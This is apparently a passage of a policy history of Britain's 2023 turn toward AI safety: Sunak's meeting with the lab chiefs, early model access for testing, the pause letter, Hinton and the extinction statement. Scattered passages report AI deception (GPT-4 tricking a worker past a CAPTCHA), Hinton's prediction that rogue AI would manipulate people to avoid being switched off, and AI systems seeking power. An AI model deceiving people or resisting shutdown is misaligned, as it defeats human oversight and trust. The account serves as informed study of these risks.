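In TIME's account, the visitors posed for photographs in Sunak's office and sat down at the long cabinet table with their advisers, facing the prime minister and his officials. They talked politely about what AI could do for the British economy until Sunak said he wanted to talk about the risks.

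The chiefs' surprise is hard to reconcile with the government's records. Officials logged the meeting as a roundtable "on the risks and opportunities from frontier AI development", with the risks first. They may have written that description afterwards, but the chiefs had other reasons to expect a discussion of risks. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had been to the White House to discuss AI on 4 May, and on 16 May Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Perhaps Sunak's bluntness surprised them more than the topic.

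In Sunak's later account, the chiefs come to him almost as a delegation, but he described the meeting differently in 2023. On 30 May he told broadcasters that he had met them to discuss guardrails and the kind of regulation that would keep people safe, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. In Washington the following week he told Sky News that he had been "bringing the companies together" for that purpose, The Independent reported. He also recalled, inaccurately, that the three men had appeared together only once before, at a hearing in Congress. The witnesses beside Altman at the Senate in May were an IBM executive and the academic Gary Marcus.

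The two accounts imply different levels of influence for the labs that day. If TIME is right, an earlier conversation or another adviser had already worried Sunak before the meeting, whereas if Sunak is right, the chiefs worried him themselves. The truth is probably in between. He had discussed the risks with DeepMind in April and spoken of guardrails on his way to the G7 summit in Japan, six days before the meeting. The joint visit may then have turned his concern into a decision. Even on TIME's account, the labs deserve much of the credit, because the only earlier conversation about risk in the log was also with one of them.

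Sunak is the only source for what the chiefs said. He recalled them telling him that the speed of progress had surprised all three of them, and that new risks were coming that he would have to deal with during his time in office. According to Dunn, OpenAI and Anthropic had given the White House a similar warning.

He did not recall any talk of extinction, although the joint statement records that the meeting covered "existential threats". He was struck by the companies' more practical admission that they had not foreseen their own progress, which weakened the white paper's case for waiting.

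Sunak had reasons in 2026 to be generous to the chiefs. He was talking to the president of a company he advised, about a meeting with the head of another. But he had said much the same in June 2023, while still prime minister. He told Sky News that "the creators themselves" had compared the risks to nuclear war and pandemics, and five days later, in a speech at London Tech Week, he cited the warnings of "the very pioneers of AI". He was relying on the authority of the technology's makers within weeks of meeting them, so this part of his recollection is probably sound.

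### The declaration of 30 May

TIME reports that Sunak was worried by a declaration arguing that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war, and asked the chiefs why they had signed it. Only the extinction statement fits that description. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published it with the signatures of all three chiefs on 30 May, six days after the meeting.

The chiefs may already have signed the statement by 24 May. The organisers collected and verified names before publication, and TIME writes only that the chiefs had signed, not that the statement was public. Sunak would then have needed an advance copy, which an adviser or one of the companies could have given him, but nobody has said so. On 30 May he treated the statement as news. He reposted it on Twitter, wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this" and told broadcasters that he wanted people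 concerned by the reports to feel reassured.

He might also have been asking about a different document, most obviously the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But the three chiefs had not signed that letter, and it did not compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war.

Sunak may instead have asked his question later, and TIME's sources may have combined two conversations. The log shows no other meeting with all three labs before the end of June. Google DeepMind was one of about thirty guests at a Downing Street dinner on 12 June, and Tech Monitor described a public conversation between Sunak and Hassabis at London Tech Week. Either occasion would have let Sunak question Hassabis but not Altman and Amodei. A telephone call might not appear in the log. No 10 was also negotiating the wording of the access agreement with the companies at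 about this time, so somebody may have raised the statement then.

The most likely explanation is faulty memory. The people who spoke to TIME were recalling events from more than a year and a half before, and the meeting and the statement had come within a week of each other. Sunak himself linked the two almost at once. When broadcasters asked him about the extinction warning on 30 May, he pointed to his meeting with the chiefs "last week". In Washington he went further and gave the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics as his reason for bringing the companies together, as if the statement had come first. An aide who had heard him say that repeatedly could easily misremember him asking about the statement at the meeting.

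This mistake makes TIME's account less reliable on the order of events, but it does not discredit the rest, which matches the other sources on who met, where, and what they discussed. The order matters for the summit and the promise of access to models, both of which the government announced in June but did not mention in its statement of 24 May.

### Who proposed the summit

TIME reports that Sunak invited the chiefs to the summit on 24 May, which implies that it was already planned by then. TIME also says the summit was planned for November, but that date must be hindsight, since the government promised only an autumn meeting when it announced the event on 7 June.

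Sunak dates his idea for a gathering on AI to the day after the meeting. He thought that night about what the chiefs had told him, and the next morning he told his team, "We need to do something about this." He wanted the gathering to be devoted to AI because he thought the subject too important to be one item at a G7 or G20 summit. He also wanted the companies to attend because, he said, private firms had developed AI, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons.

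Sunak recalled that some of his own people worried about organising a global summit in six months on a subject that had never had one. He compared their reaction to *Yes, Prime Minister*, the BBC comedy in which officials call a plan brave when they think it foolish. If he remembers this correctly, the summit was his own project rather than a department's.

Others say that the chiefs proposed the summit. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak that May and argued that the UK could lead an international summit on governing AI. Their account is second-hand, from a 2024 Politico article by Vincent Manancourt, and they do not say which of the chiefs made the suggestion or how firmly. It is still plausible, because Sunak described Britain in the joint statement as "well placed to lead the international discussion" on guardrails, which is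 close to what the chiefs reportedly told him. Both accounts could be true if one of the chiefs mentioned a summit at the meeting and Sunak decided overnight. He would be more likely to remember his decision than the hint that came before it.

The Daily Mail's reporting that week points to Conservative MPs as another source of pressure. On 26 May Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, at a government office in Darlington. Churchill (2023), in *Rishi and Google plot ways to police AI*, reported the next day that the two had discussed an international agency to police AI, and that Sunak's own MPs were pressing him to host an annual international summit on the subject. Churchill did not report that Sunak had decided to hold one. Sunak may have kept his decision quiet until he had sounded out other governments, or it may have been less definite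 on 25 May than he now remembers.

Churchill also wrote that Sunak already considered the white paper out of date and was planning a rapid overhaul of the rules. No overhaul followed, so the story is better evidence of the mood in No 10 at the end of May than of what the government intended to do.

Politico had reported by about 6 June that Sunak wanted to host a summit in the autumn, so he probably decided in the fortnight after 24 May. The extinction statement appeared in the middle of that fortnight. If his own dating is right, the statement cannot have given him the idea, though it could have made him more committed to a plan that was still tentative.

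Peers had suggested a London summit years earlier and Sunak's MPs were now pressing for one, but neither group could promise that the labs would attend. A summit about AI models would have achieved little without the handful of companies that had built them, and after 24 May Sunak had good reason to think that they would come.

### Early or priority access to models

In his speech of 12 June, Sunak announced that the labs had promised "early or priority access" to their models. He hoped this would help Britain build better evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it is dangerous.

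TIME credits Sunak with winning this promise of access on 24 May. The joint statement mentions only voluntary actions that the labs were "considering", which would fit an agreement in principle whose wording was not yet settled. If TIME is right, the government asked for access and the companies agreed, so this was one point on which Sunak influenced the labs, and probably the most concrete result of the meeting.

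The wording he announced was vague. "Early access" suggests that testers see a model before the public does, but "priority access" could mean only that they are served first once the model is on sale. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that nobody yet knew what the companies had agreed to share.

According to TIME, the small team in Downing Street that had to make sense of the promise faced several practical questions.

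- Would the labs hand over a model's weights, which would let researchers examine its inner workings, or only let them type questions into it?
- Would the government run the models on its own secure computers? Officials wanted to know whether a model could reveal classified information, such as nuclear secrets, and could not safely ask about such things on a company's machines.
- If the tests ran on the companies' computers, could the companies watch? Some researchers feared that a lab that knew the questions could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour.

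The labs refused to hand over the weights because they were their most valuable property, and the labs had spent millions of dollars protecting them from thieves. They also feared that if they gave the weights to one government, others would demand them too, including undemocratic ones. British officials soon found that they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately admitted that it had been a mistake to ask for more.

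The two sides compromised on snooping. The labs agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests on their servers and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models and use harmless substitutes. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of what became the AI Safety Institute, gave TIME the example of a virus. If a model can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus, it can do so for a dangerous one, so testers never need to mention the dangerous one.

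Sunak announced early access again at his summit in November 2023, but *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that there were still few details. The summit extended the arrangement to other governments, which may be why Sunak now remembers access as an achievement of the summit. He told the podcast that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and Clifford had made a similar argument to MPs.

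The promise did lead to tests. By January 2025 the institute had examined 16 models, TIME reported, including at least three of the most advanced before their release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini test said it had found no significant new risks. The institute often does not publish its results or say whether a company acted on them, and it does not certify any model as safe. The arrangement has lasted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reported in July that the institute was the only body outside the United States to have had early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

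A vague promise in 2023 became a working system after months of negotiation. It still depended on companies' goodwill, because in early 2025 no British law obliged them to show the institute anything.

### Whether the companies were protecting themselves

Critics have accused the AI companies of talking about distant catastrophes for their own benefit. Such talk makes their products sound powerful, and it may distract lawmakers from harms those products already cause, which governments could regulate now. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) made part of this charge, arguing that the extinction statement's lack of detail probably attracted Altman and Amodei, since the statement promoted the technology without committing them to anything.

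Altman gave the critics more material by resisting European rules on existing models in the same week that he discussed existential threats with Sunak. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's AI Act, a broad law still in draft, and then partly withdrew the threat. Ritchie and colleagues note that in June the European Parliament added duties for the providers of general-purpose systems, which would have to be open with the firms that built products on them.

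The statement's organisers replied that governments did not have to choose. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* called it crucial to deal with the harms that AI was already causing. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that regulators could manage "urgent, ongoing harms" such as disinformation at the same time as the larger risks. He explained the brevity that Fortune found suspicious by saying that longer statements lose their main point and that people object to small details. That may be true, and the brevity may also have suited the companies.

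Meta's behaviour also counts against the charge. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then chief lobbyist for Meta, the owner of Facebook, complained at the time of the summit that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI". If frightening the public were good business for everyone who sells AI, Clegg would have had no reason to object. However, Meta competed with the three labs and had different interests. His complaint is therefore evidence against an industry-wide plan, but it leaves open whether OpenAI in particular gained from the alarm.

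The British record is the strongest evidence against the claim that the companies were trying to divert Sunak. Before the chiefs came to Downing Street, ministers had decided not to regulate foundation models and to leave present harms to existing regulators, so there was almost nothing to divert him from. If the companies had only wanted to keep British rules away from their products, they could have said nothing and relied on the white paper. By telling the prime minister that their technology was surprising them, they risked changing his mind about regulation, and for a few days at the end of May the Daily Mail thought they had. The meeting also covered nearer dangers, since the joint statement lists disinformation and national security before existential threats.

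Still, the labs gave up little. They kept their model weights, promised access in words that committed them to little, and gained seats at an international summit. When Sunak's government replied to the white paper's consultation in February 2024, it accepted that all countries would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems but introduced none. That served the companies' interests, but it also matched what Sunak had believed before he met them. He said in 2026 that he had feared a heavy-handed government would stifle the technology at birth, and his ministers had made the same argument in the white paper. His own convictions are enough to explain the lack of a law, and no published account shows the chiefs asking him not to pass one.

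The Next Web made a milder criticism in June 2023 that has held up better. It argued that because Britain had no legal framework for advanced AI, the companies it was consulting could shape its approach to safety, even if they acted in good faith. This is roughly what happened over the model weights. According to TIME, officials concluded that keeping the labs friendly mattered more than winning the argument, because the whole programme depended on access that the labs could withdraw. Irving told TIME that such a relationship was "hard to avoid" in a purely voluntary system.

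The same imbalance appears in Sunak's diary. Between April and June 2023 officials logged five meetings at which he discussed AI by name. Four were with AI developers or investors (Greylock, DeepMind, the three labs together, and Google). At the Google meeting he discussed both regulatory guardrails and the company's investments in Britain. The fifth meeting was with Universal Music Group, about what AI would mean for the music industry. The log shows no meeting about AI with a university, a trade union or a civil liberties group. His ministers and advisers saw other people, and the log does not cover what he read or whom he telephoned.

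## Scientists' public warnings: the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton and the extinction statement

Scientists were warning the public about AI while the heads of the AI companies were meeting Sunak in private. An open letter in March called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google at the start of May so he could speak about the dangers. On 30 May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction. The government responded to all of these warnings, but in very different ways.

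### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The halt was to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and if the companies did not agree to one quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

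The signatories of the pause letter argued that AI systems were starting to match people at general tasks while companies raced to build "digital minds" that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether society should let machines flood it with propaganda, take all the jobs and eventually replace people, and said that unelected technology executives should not make these decisions. OpenAI had recently written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories said that point had arrived.

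The pause letter proposed that companies and outside experts use the pause to agree on safety rules, with independent auditors checking that the companies followed them. It did not call for a halt to AI research in general. The rules had to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody knew how to meet that standard for models whose workings nobody understood, so a government that took it literally would have been committing to a pause much longer than six months.

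The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, the British co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Several Oxford and Cambridge academics and at least three DeepMind researchers also signed. By early May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

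The Future of Life Institute dates the letter to 22 March, a week before the white paper, but the public heard of it on the day the white paper came out. Kahn (2023) reported it in Fortune on the morning of 29 March, when it had just over 1,100 signatures. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he signed. The Future of Life Institute's staff explain in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that somebody shared the letter on social media before they were ready to publish. Ministers could hardly have rewritten the white paper in time, even if a leaked copy had reached them.

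### The government's reply to the letter

Members of both Houses of Parliament submitted questions about the letter on 30 March. Paul Scully, the minister for the digital economy, replied for the science department on 17 April (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He said that people had questioned whether some of the signatures were genuine, and that some researchers whose work the letter cited had raised concerns about it. He added that the letter was not "expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government".

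Scully's point about the signatures was fair but out of date. The institute had admitted on 31 March that people had maliciously added false names before publication, and said it had since made sure that the names at the top were genuine. Scully did not say which researchers had objected. The institute had cited both a 2021 paper on the dangers of existing language models and *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines that outthink humanity, to support the same sentence about "profound risks", and people who worked on present harms may well have disliked seeing the two cited together. His last point was weak, since the signatories had asked governments in general to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop.

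A peer had asked whether Britain would work for a six-month pause through the United Nations Security Council. According to Parallel Parliament, the Foreign Office replied on the same day, saying it agreed on the need for international collaboration. It did not mention a pause.

Scully also claimed that the white paper's plans were "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter. The match was poor.

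| What the signatories wanted | The government's position in spring 2023 |
|---|---|
| A halt to training above GPT-4 | Regulators would look at uses of AI, not at training |
| New authorities dedicated to AI | Ministers ruled out a new regulator |
| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | A consultation question about reporting computing power |
| Liability for harm from AI | Ministers feared that too much legal responsibility on developers would hamper innovation |
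| Public money for technical safety research | A taskforce whose first job was national capability |

In June the government moved towards one of the letter's requests by giving the taskforce safety research to do. Many other people had asked for the same thing by then, so this is weak evidence that the letter had any influence.

A pause also conflicted with the white paper's rule about uses, since companies train a model before anyone uses it. On the day of the white paper, Scully told an MP that the government's approach was about "real risks" and sparing businesses unnecessary burdens, according to Parallel Parliament. To accept even a temporary halt, ministers would have had to treat making a model as dangerous in itself, just as they were publishing the opposite view. Russell pressed them to do so in the Guardian on 2 April. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer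 humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023) summarises his article as an argument that governments must step in if big technology firms refuse to see the risks. Jeremy Hunt answered later that month that no country could opt out of the race.

The letter drew attention for longer in Parliament than in government. Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Lord Skidelsky, the economic historian, quoted it when peers debated advanced AI on 24 July (House of Lords Library, 2023). He made the proposal sound more drastic than it was by describing it as a government moratorium on systems more powerful than ChatGPT. The signatories had asked the companies to act first and had set the limit at the more powerful GPT-4.

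### The cabinet meeting of 18 April

The day after Scully's reply, the cabinet heard a briefing on AI's uses and risks from Sir Jeremy Fleming, head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Dame Angela McLean, the new chief scientific adviser. LBC's *GCHQ chief warns ministers at Cabinet meeting of AI risks* (2023) reported that Downing Street gave few details but mentioned disinformation. Sunak closed the discussion by saying that AI could be "one of the most important policies we pursue in the next few years".

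Six weeks before the extinction statement, and before Hinton left Google, a journalist asked whether ministers had considered an existential threat to humanity from AI. Sunak's official spokesman replied defensively that the government was "well aware of the potential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", and said that Michelle Donelan's department was leading on the issue. On 24 May Sunak discussed it himself with the people who ran the AI companies.

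The public argument that followed the pause letter may explain why the journalist asked, but the letter seems less likely to have influenced what ministers decided. They agreed at the meeting that regulation should keep people safe "without preventing innovation", which was already their policy.

### Hinton leaves Google

Newspapers call Hinton a "godfather of AI". He was born in Britain and made his career largely in Canada. In 2012 he and his students at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition system that outperformed its rivals by so much that researchers around the world took up deep learning, the technique behind today's models. One of those students, Ilya Sutskever, became OpenAI's chief scientist. Hinton shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

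Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google at the start of May 2023. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported Hinton's explanation that he wanted to speak more freely about the harm AI might do. The Irish Times recalled a month later that he had warned that people could use AI to do harm and that it might end humanity. Within days of his resignation, Hinton said that both Elon Musk and the White House had sought his advice, Royle (2023) reported in Fortune in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*.

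Chloe Smith, Britain's acting technology secretary, and Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, also each met Hinton on 10 May "to discuss AI", according to the science department's log of ministers' meetings (DSIT (2023)). The only public account of what Smith thought is a notice reprinted on an electronics trade site, Electronic Specifier's *Secretary of State Chloe Smith meets with ‘godfather of AI’*, which does not indicate what Hinton told her. In it she called the white paper's principles strong and its framework "adaptable, proportionate, and flexible". The notice also mentions the growth that foundation models might bring.

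On 9 May a peer asked what the government made of Hinton's concerns. Camrose replied on 22 May, two days before Sunak met the AI company chiefs. In his answer, published on Parallel Parliament, he said that he and Smith had talked to Hinton about risks, opportunities and the role of government. He also described the white paper's plans for spotting new dangers, including a register of AI risks. Hinton had won a hearing from the responsible ministers within about ten days of giving up his job to raise the alarm, but the department's policy was the same afterwards.

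Smith may still have told Sunak about some of the conversation. She was at the cabinet table with him on 24 May, according to the UK government, but nobody has reported what she said there.

### The conversation with Alex Burghart

Hinton also met Alex Burghart, a minister in the Cabinet Office, and somebody who was there gave Dunn an account of the meeting. A former official told Dunn that until then the government had worried about a "Terminator 2 scenario" in which chatbots run amok and launch nuclear weapons. Hinton thought that was a risk too, but he was more worried about AI's ability to influence people. He reminded Burghart that Donald Trump, whom nobody thought superintelligent, had sent thousands of people to the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do.

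The argument is a good one to put to a politician because it shows that keeping machines away from missiles would not be enough. A system that can persuade people could act through those who have the access it lacks. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, reported in October 2023 that Hinton expected rogue AI to learn to manipulate people so that they would not switch it off.

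The comparison with Trump is weaker than it sounds, because he was the sitting president and many people in the crowd had followed him for years. Persuasion may depend more on position and loyalty than on intelligence, and a cleverer speaker without them might achieve little. Later research gives Hinton some support. Dunn describes a study, led by Kobi Hackenburg, of chatbots' conversations with nearly 80,000 British people. The researchers found that the chatbots were very persuasive and becoming more so, though the chatbots also made things up. But changing someone's opinion in a conversation is very different from getting a crowd to storm a parliament.

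Dunn places Burghart's meeting with Hinton "shortly after" ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but the Cabinet Office (2023) logged one on 18 May 2023, with the purpose "Discuss AI risks". The log covers only April to June, so they may have spoken earlier. The May date is more plausible, though, because Hinton had just left Google to speak freely and had met two other ministers the week before.

The difference of nearly six months changes what the meeting could have influenced. In the winter of 2022 it would have come before the white paper and might have explained why officials listed existential risk there at all. On 18 May it came too late for the white paper and for the taskforce's funding, and Sunak was in Japan, already talking to reporters about guardrails. Burghart had six days to pass on the warning before the prime minister met the company chiefs, but no published account records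 that he did. The joint statement of 24 May put disinformation first among the risks, but that need not have come from Hinton, since the head of GCHQ had raised disinformation in cabinet a month earlier.

Dunn writes that Hinton brought the issue "to Downing Street". The UK government lists no meeting between him and Sunak from April to June. In a later interview with the BBC's Newsnight, reprinted in The Namibian as *We'll need universal basic income*, Hinton said that "people in Downing Street" had consulted him. He recalled advising them to consider a universal basic income, a fixed payment to every citizen, because he feared that AI would take many mundane jobs. This may not be the contact Dunn describes, and the government did not take that advice. Hinton's warnings certainly reached ministers and probably reached Sunak's staff, but nothing the government announced in June can be traced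 to him.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published its signed statement on Tuesday 30 May. It reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..."

More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement by the time Roose reported it in the New York Times. They included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who had visited Downing Street a week earlier. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and OpenAI's Sutskever had also signed. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories also included Martin Hellman, a Turing Award winner; Dawn Song, the most cited scholar in computer security; AI professors from Chinese universities; and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

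The pause letter had attracted few people from the leading labs because it called on them to stop work. The organisers of the new statement deliberately left out specific demands. Dan Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about which risks mattered and what to do about them. In a preamble quoted by DW, his organisation wrote that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had shared their worries only in private.

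He drew his case for acting early from the dangers the statement names. Few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, he said, so governments should set up institutions for AI before they were caught off guard, and countries had already cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. He told ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The statement did not say how AI might cause extinction, but the center's website did offer some routes. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in a note to clients that week, listed them:

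- people using AI to make weapons;
- misinformation;
- "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so many tasks to machines that they can no longer govern themselves;
- small groups using AI to lock in an oppressive system;
- AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

Hendrycks's center first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached several of the labs, where some employees signed it, so Sunak could have asked the labs' chiefs about it on 24 May, as TIME reported.

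### How Sunak used the statement

Sunak responded to the extinction statement within hours. His official log for 30 May lists a meeting about illegal vaping with Kent's trading standards officers and others, so he was probably reacting to the news rather than making a planned announcement. He reassured the public and told broadcasters that he saw a "leadership role" for Britain, working "not just with the companies, but with countries around the world", STV News reported.

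The extinction statement surely helped the idea of a summit along, but Sunak's international plans were older. By the week the statement came out, according to Ropes & Gray, he had reportedly already raised global rules for AI with the leaders of the G7, whose meeting in Japan had ended more than a week before. The word "existential" had also appeared before the extinction statement, in the joint statement of 24 May.

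MPs had been pushing in the same direction. LBC reported that Greg Clark, the Conservative chairman of the Commons science committee, urged ministers during Smith's time in office to "seize the initiative" on international standards for AI. Ropes & Gray noted that members of several parties wanted a separate AI bill, which might create a new regulator.

The extinction statement gave Sunak a justification for a course he was already on. From 30 May he could cite hundreds of named experts to other governments instead of private warnings from three businessmen, and his officials cited the experts when they announced the summit a week later. Of the three scientific warnings, it is also the only one whose wording he is known to have adopted.

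### The scientists who disagreed

The signatures made the field look more united than it was. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed by 30 May, and the center pointed out that no leader from Meta had. Hayward suggested in the New Statesman the next day that a single sentence was perhaps the only thing everyone would sign, because they disagreed about where the technology was going.

Roose reported the sceptics' main objection, that AI was still too immature to threaten anybody's existence and that biased and wrong answers were a more pressing problem. Others replied that AI already outperformed people in some areas and would soon do so in more because it was improving so fast. The two sides were partly discussing different systems. Few of the signatories thought that the chatbots of 2023 could wipe out humanity, and a sceptic could be right about those chatbots but wrong about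 their successors. The two sides disagreed mainly about how fast AI would progress and whether anybody would learn to control it in time.

Roose also noticed a gap in the signatories' case, because researchers who predicted large-scale disruption sometimes did not explain how it would happen. Hinton's argument about persuasion and the center's list of possible routes are attempts to explain it, but the list does not show how likely any of them is. The signatories could reply that nobody can describe in advance how a more capable opponent will win. That is reasonable, but it also makes the claim hard to test and gives little help to a minister deciding how much to spend on the danger.

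Some critics called the pause letter hype. The institute's staff answered that many leading scientists thought general AI achievable and that companies were openly trying to build it. They conceded that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this", and pointed instead to harms that did not depend on general AI. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model meant for designing medicines could also design chemical weapons, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-4, during testing, tricked a worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out robots. These examples show that people can misuse models and that models can deceive, but they are weak evidence about extinction.

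Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who wrote to Smith on 6 June, feared that talk of existential risk would crowd out better-founded concerns. The institute had already said that it took discrimination, misinformation and job losses seriously, and had listed laws it had backed against them, including the European Union's AI Act. Both kinds of risk can in principle get attention, but Sunak's June announcements added research on extreme risks and gave regulators no new powers over the harms Lawrence thought they should address.

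Critics said that the pause would let other countries catch up, which was close to Hunt's objection. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control. But it also admitted that the safety measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and a longer pause would have revived the concern about rivals. The institute hoped that a brief halt would create the political will for the remaining work.

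Sunak addressed the disagreement in a speech in London on 26 October 2023, days before his summit. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he discussed terrorism, cyber attacks, fraud and child abuse before a loss of human control, which he placed among the "most unlikely but extreme cases". He then quoted the extinction statement in full. He told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk and said that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act because the consequences would be very serious and so many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

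Sunak's view of how likely an AI catastrophe was had hardly changed since March, when officials classed existential risk as high impact and low probability. Ministers had thought then that this called for a central team to monitor the risk. Sunak now thought it called for a summit and a public body to test the models because, he said, the developers were worried. When he gave this reason, he did not mention Geoffrey Hinton, who had less to gain from being believed than they did and had left Google to give much the same warning.

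## Ian Hogarth's essay and his appointment

Between the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation, the British investor Ian Hogarth published a warning about advanced AI in the Financial Times. About two months later, Sunak put him in charge of the Foundation Model Taskforce. No one else who wrote a public warning that spring took charge of a government body. There is little evidence that the essay persuaded Sunak to change the government's course, but it probably helped Hogarth get the job.

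Hogarth co-founded the concert listings company Songkick and later the venture capital fund Plural. Since 2018 he has co-written the annual State of AI report. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) reports that he had invested in more than 50 AI companies. He told the magazine that the people building them had shown him where the world was heading before the public could see it. "It made me feel quite uncomfortable," he said.

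### The argument of the essay

Hogarth's essay begins with a machine learning researcher he knew telling him that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive at any time "from now onwards". Hogarth noted that other estimates ran from a decade to half a century or more. He asked the researcher whether he should be warning people, and thought the man felt the responsibility but was being carried along by the pace of progress. As quoted in Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, Hogarth then thought of his four-year-old son and went from shock to anger, because a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth "without democratic oversight".

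He then renamed the technology "God-like AI", because he thought a three-letter abbreviation hid its importance. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it. He wrote that nobody had built one or could say when it would happen. It might escape human control or understanding and lead to "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race".

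This is a much stronger idea than AI that can do most of what people can. A machine might match people at most tasks and still be unable to transform the world. Hogarth connected the two ideas at the end of the essay, where he predicted that somebody would eventually remove humans from AI's learning process, and that the system would then improve itself without limit. Much of his case for extinction rests on that prediction. His case for oversight depends on it less, because he also objected to who makes the decisions.

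According to Longreads, Hogarth saw "two paths to disaster". AI was already harming particular groups of people, and it might also one day rapidly affect all life. He illustrated the larger danger with an example from a lecture by Stuart Russell, the AI textbook author. In it, the United Nations asks an AI system to make the oceans less acidic without producing anything toxic or harming fish. The system invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

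The example shows how a machine could follow its instructions and still kill everyone, because the people who wrote them forgot something. It assumes that nobody tests the catalyst before releasing it. Hogarth wanted companies to spend more on alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what people actually want.

Hogarth, who owned a small stake in Anthropic, wrote that 42 per cent of its team had been working on alignment in 2021, which he called a substantial investment. His only criticism of the company was that it was "locked in the same race" as DeepMind and OpenAI. If he is right, better intentions inside the companies won't solve the problem, because a company that slows down for safety falls behind the others.

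He took another example from OpenAI. On 17 March Jan Leike, its head of alignment, asked on Twitter whether people should pause before building language models into the whole economy, since the technology was immature and nobody understood how it worked. Days later OpenAI announced that it had connected GPT-4 to outside tools, including the workplace messaging service Slack.

Hogarth later told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the computing power available to a single model had grown 100 million times in a decade, and that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had gone from $20 million to $20 billion (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023, the transcript of a hearing on 12 September). He thought computing power might grow by as much as another million times in the next ten years, though perhaps more slowly than before. This forecast is a guess about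 what investors will pay for. He reasoned that more computing power had made models more capable, capable models would make money, and the money would buy more computing power.

### What Hogarth wanted done

Hogarth urged people in government to hold hearings and question the heads of the AI companies under oath about when they expected to build God-like AI. He wanted these executives to hand over a complete record of the security problems they had found in their current models, provide evidence that they understood how those models worked, and face cross-examination by independent experts. He asked staff at the leading labs to put the same questions to their bosses.

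He also wanted the labs to coordinate or even merge, and pointed out that OpenAI's charter expressed a willingness to "merge and assist". He supported significant regulation and a plan to turn the companies into something like Cern, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together.

A merger would end competition between the companies that joined it. It would also put the most powerful technology in the world under a single management, so Hogarth's complaint about a small group making decisions for everyone would still apply unless governments controlled the new body. His later evidence to peers suggests that the merged laboratory would soon face new rivals. He said that there was one model on the scale of GPT-3 when OpenAI trained it, and that there must now be more than 100, because computing power keeps getting cheaper.

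Hogarth wrote that he understood why people wanted to believe in a machine that could cure cancer. His younger sister, a doctor, had died of a brain tumour in 2015 while the family hoped for a new treatment. He still thought the risks of continuing without proper governance were too high. He said he would keep investing in safety companies and in narrowly useful AI, but would no longer fund companies that added to the race.

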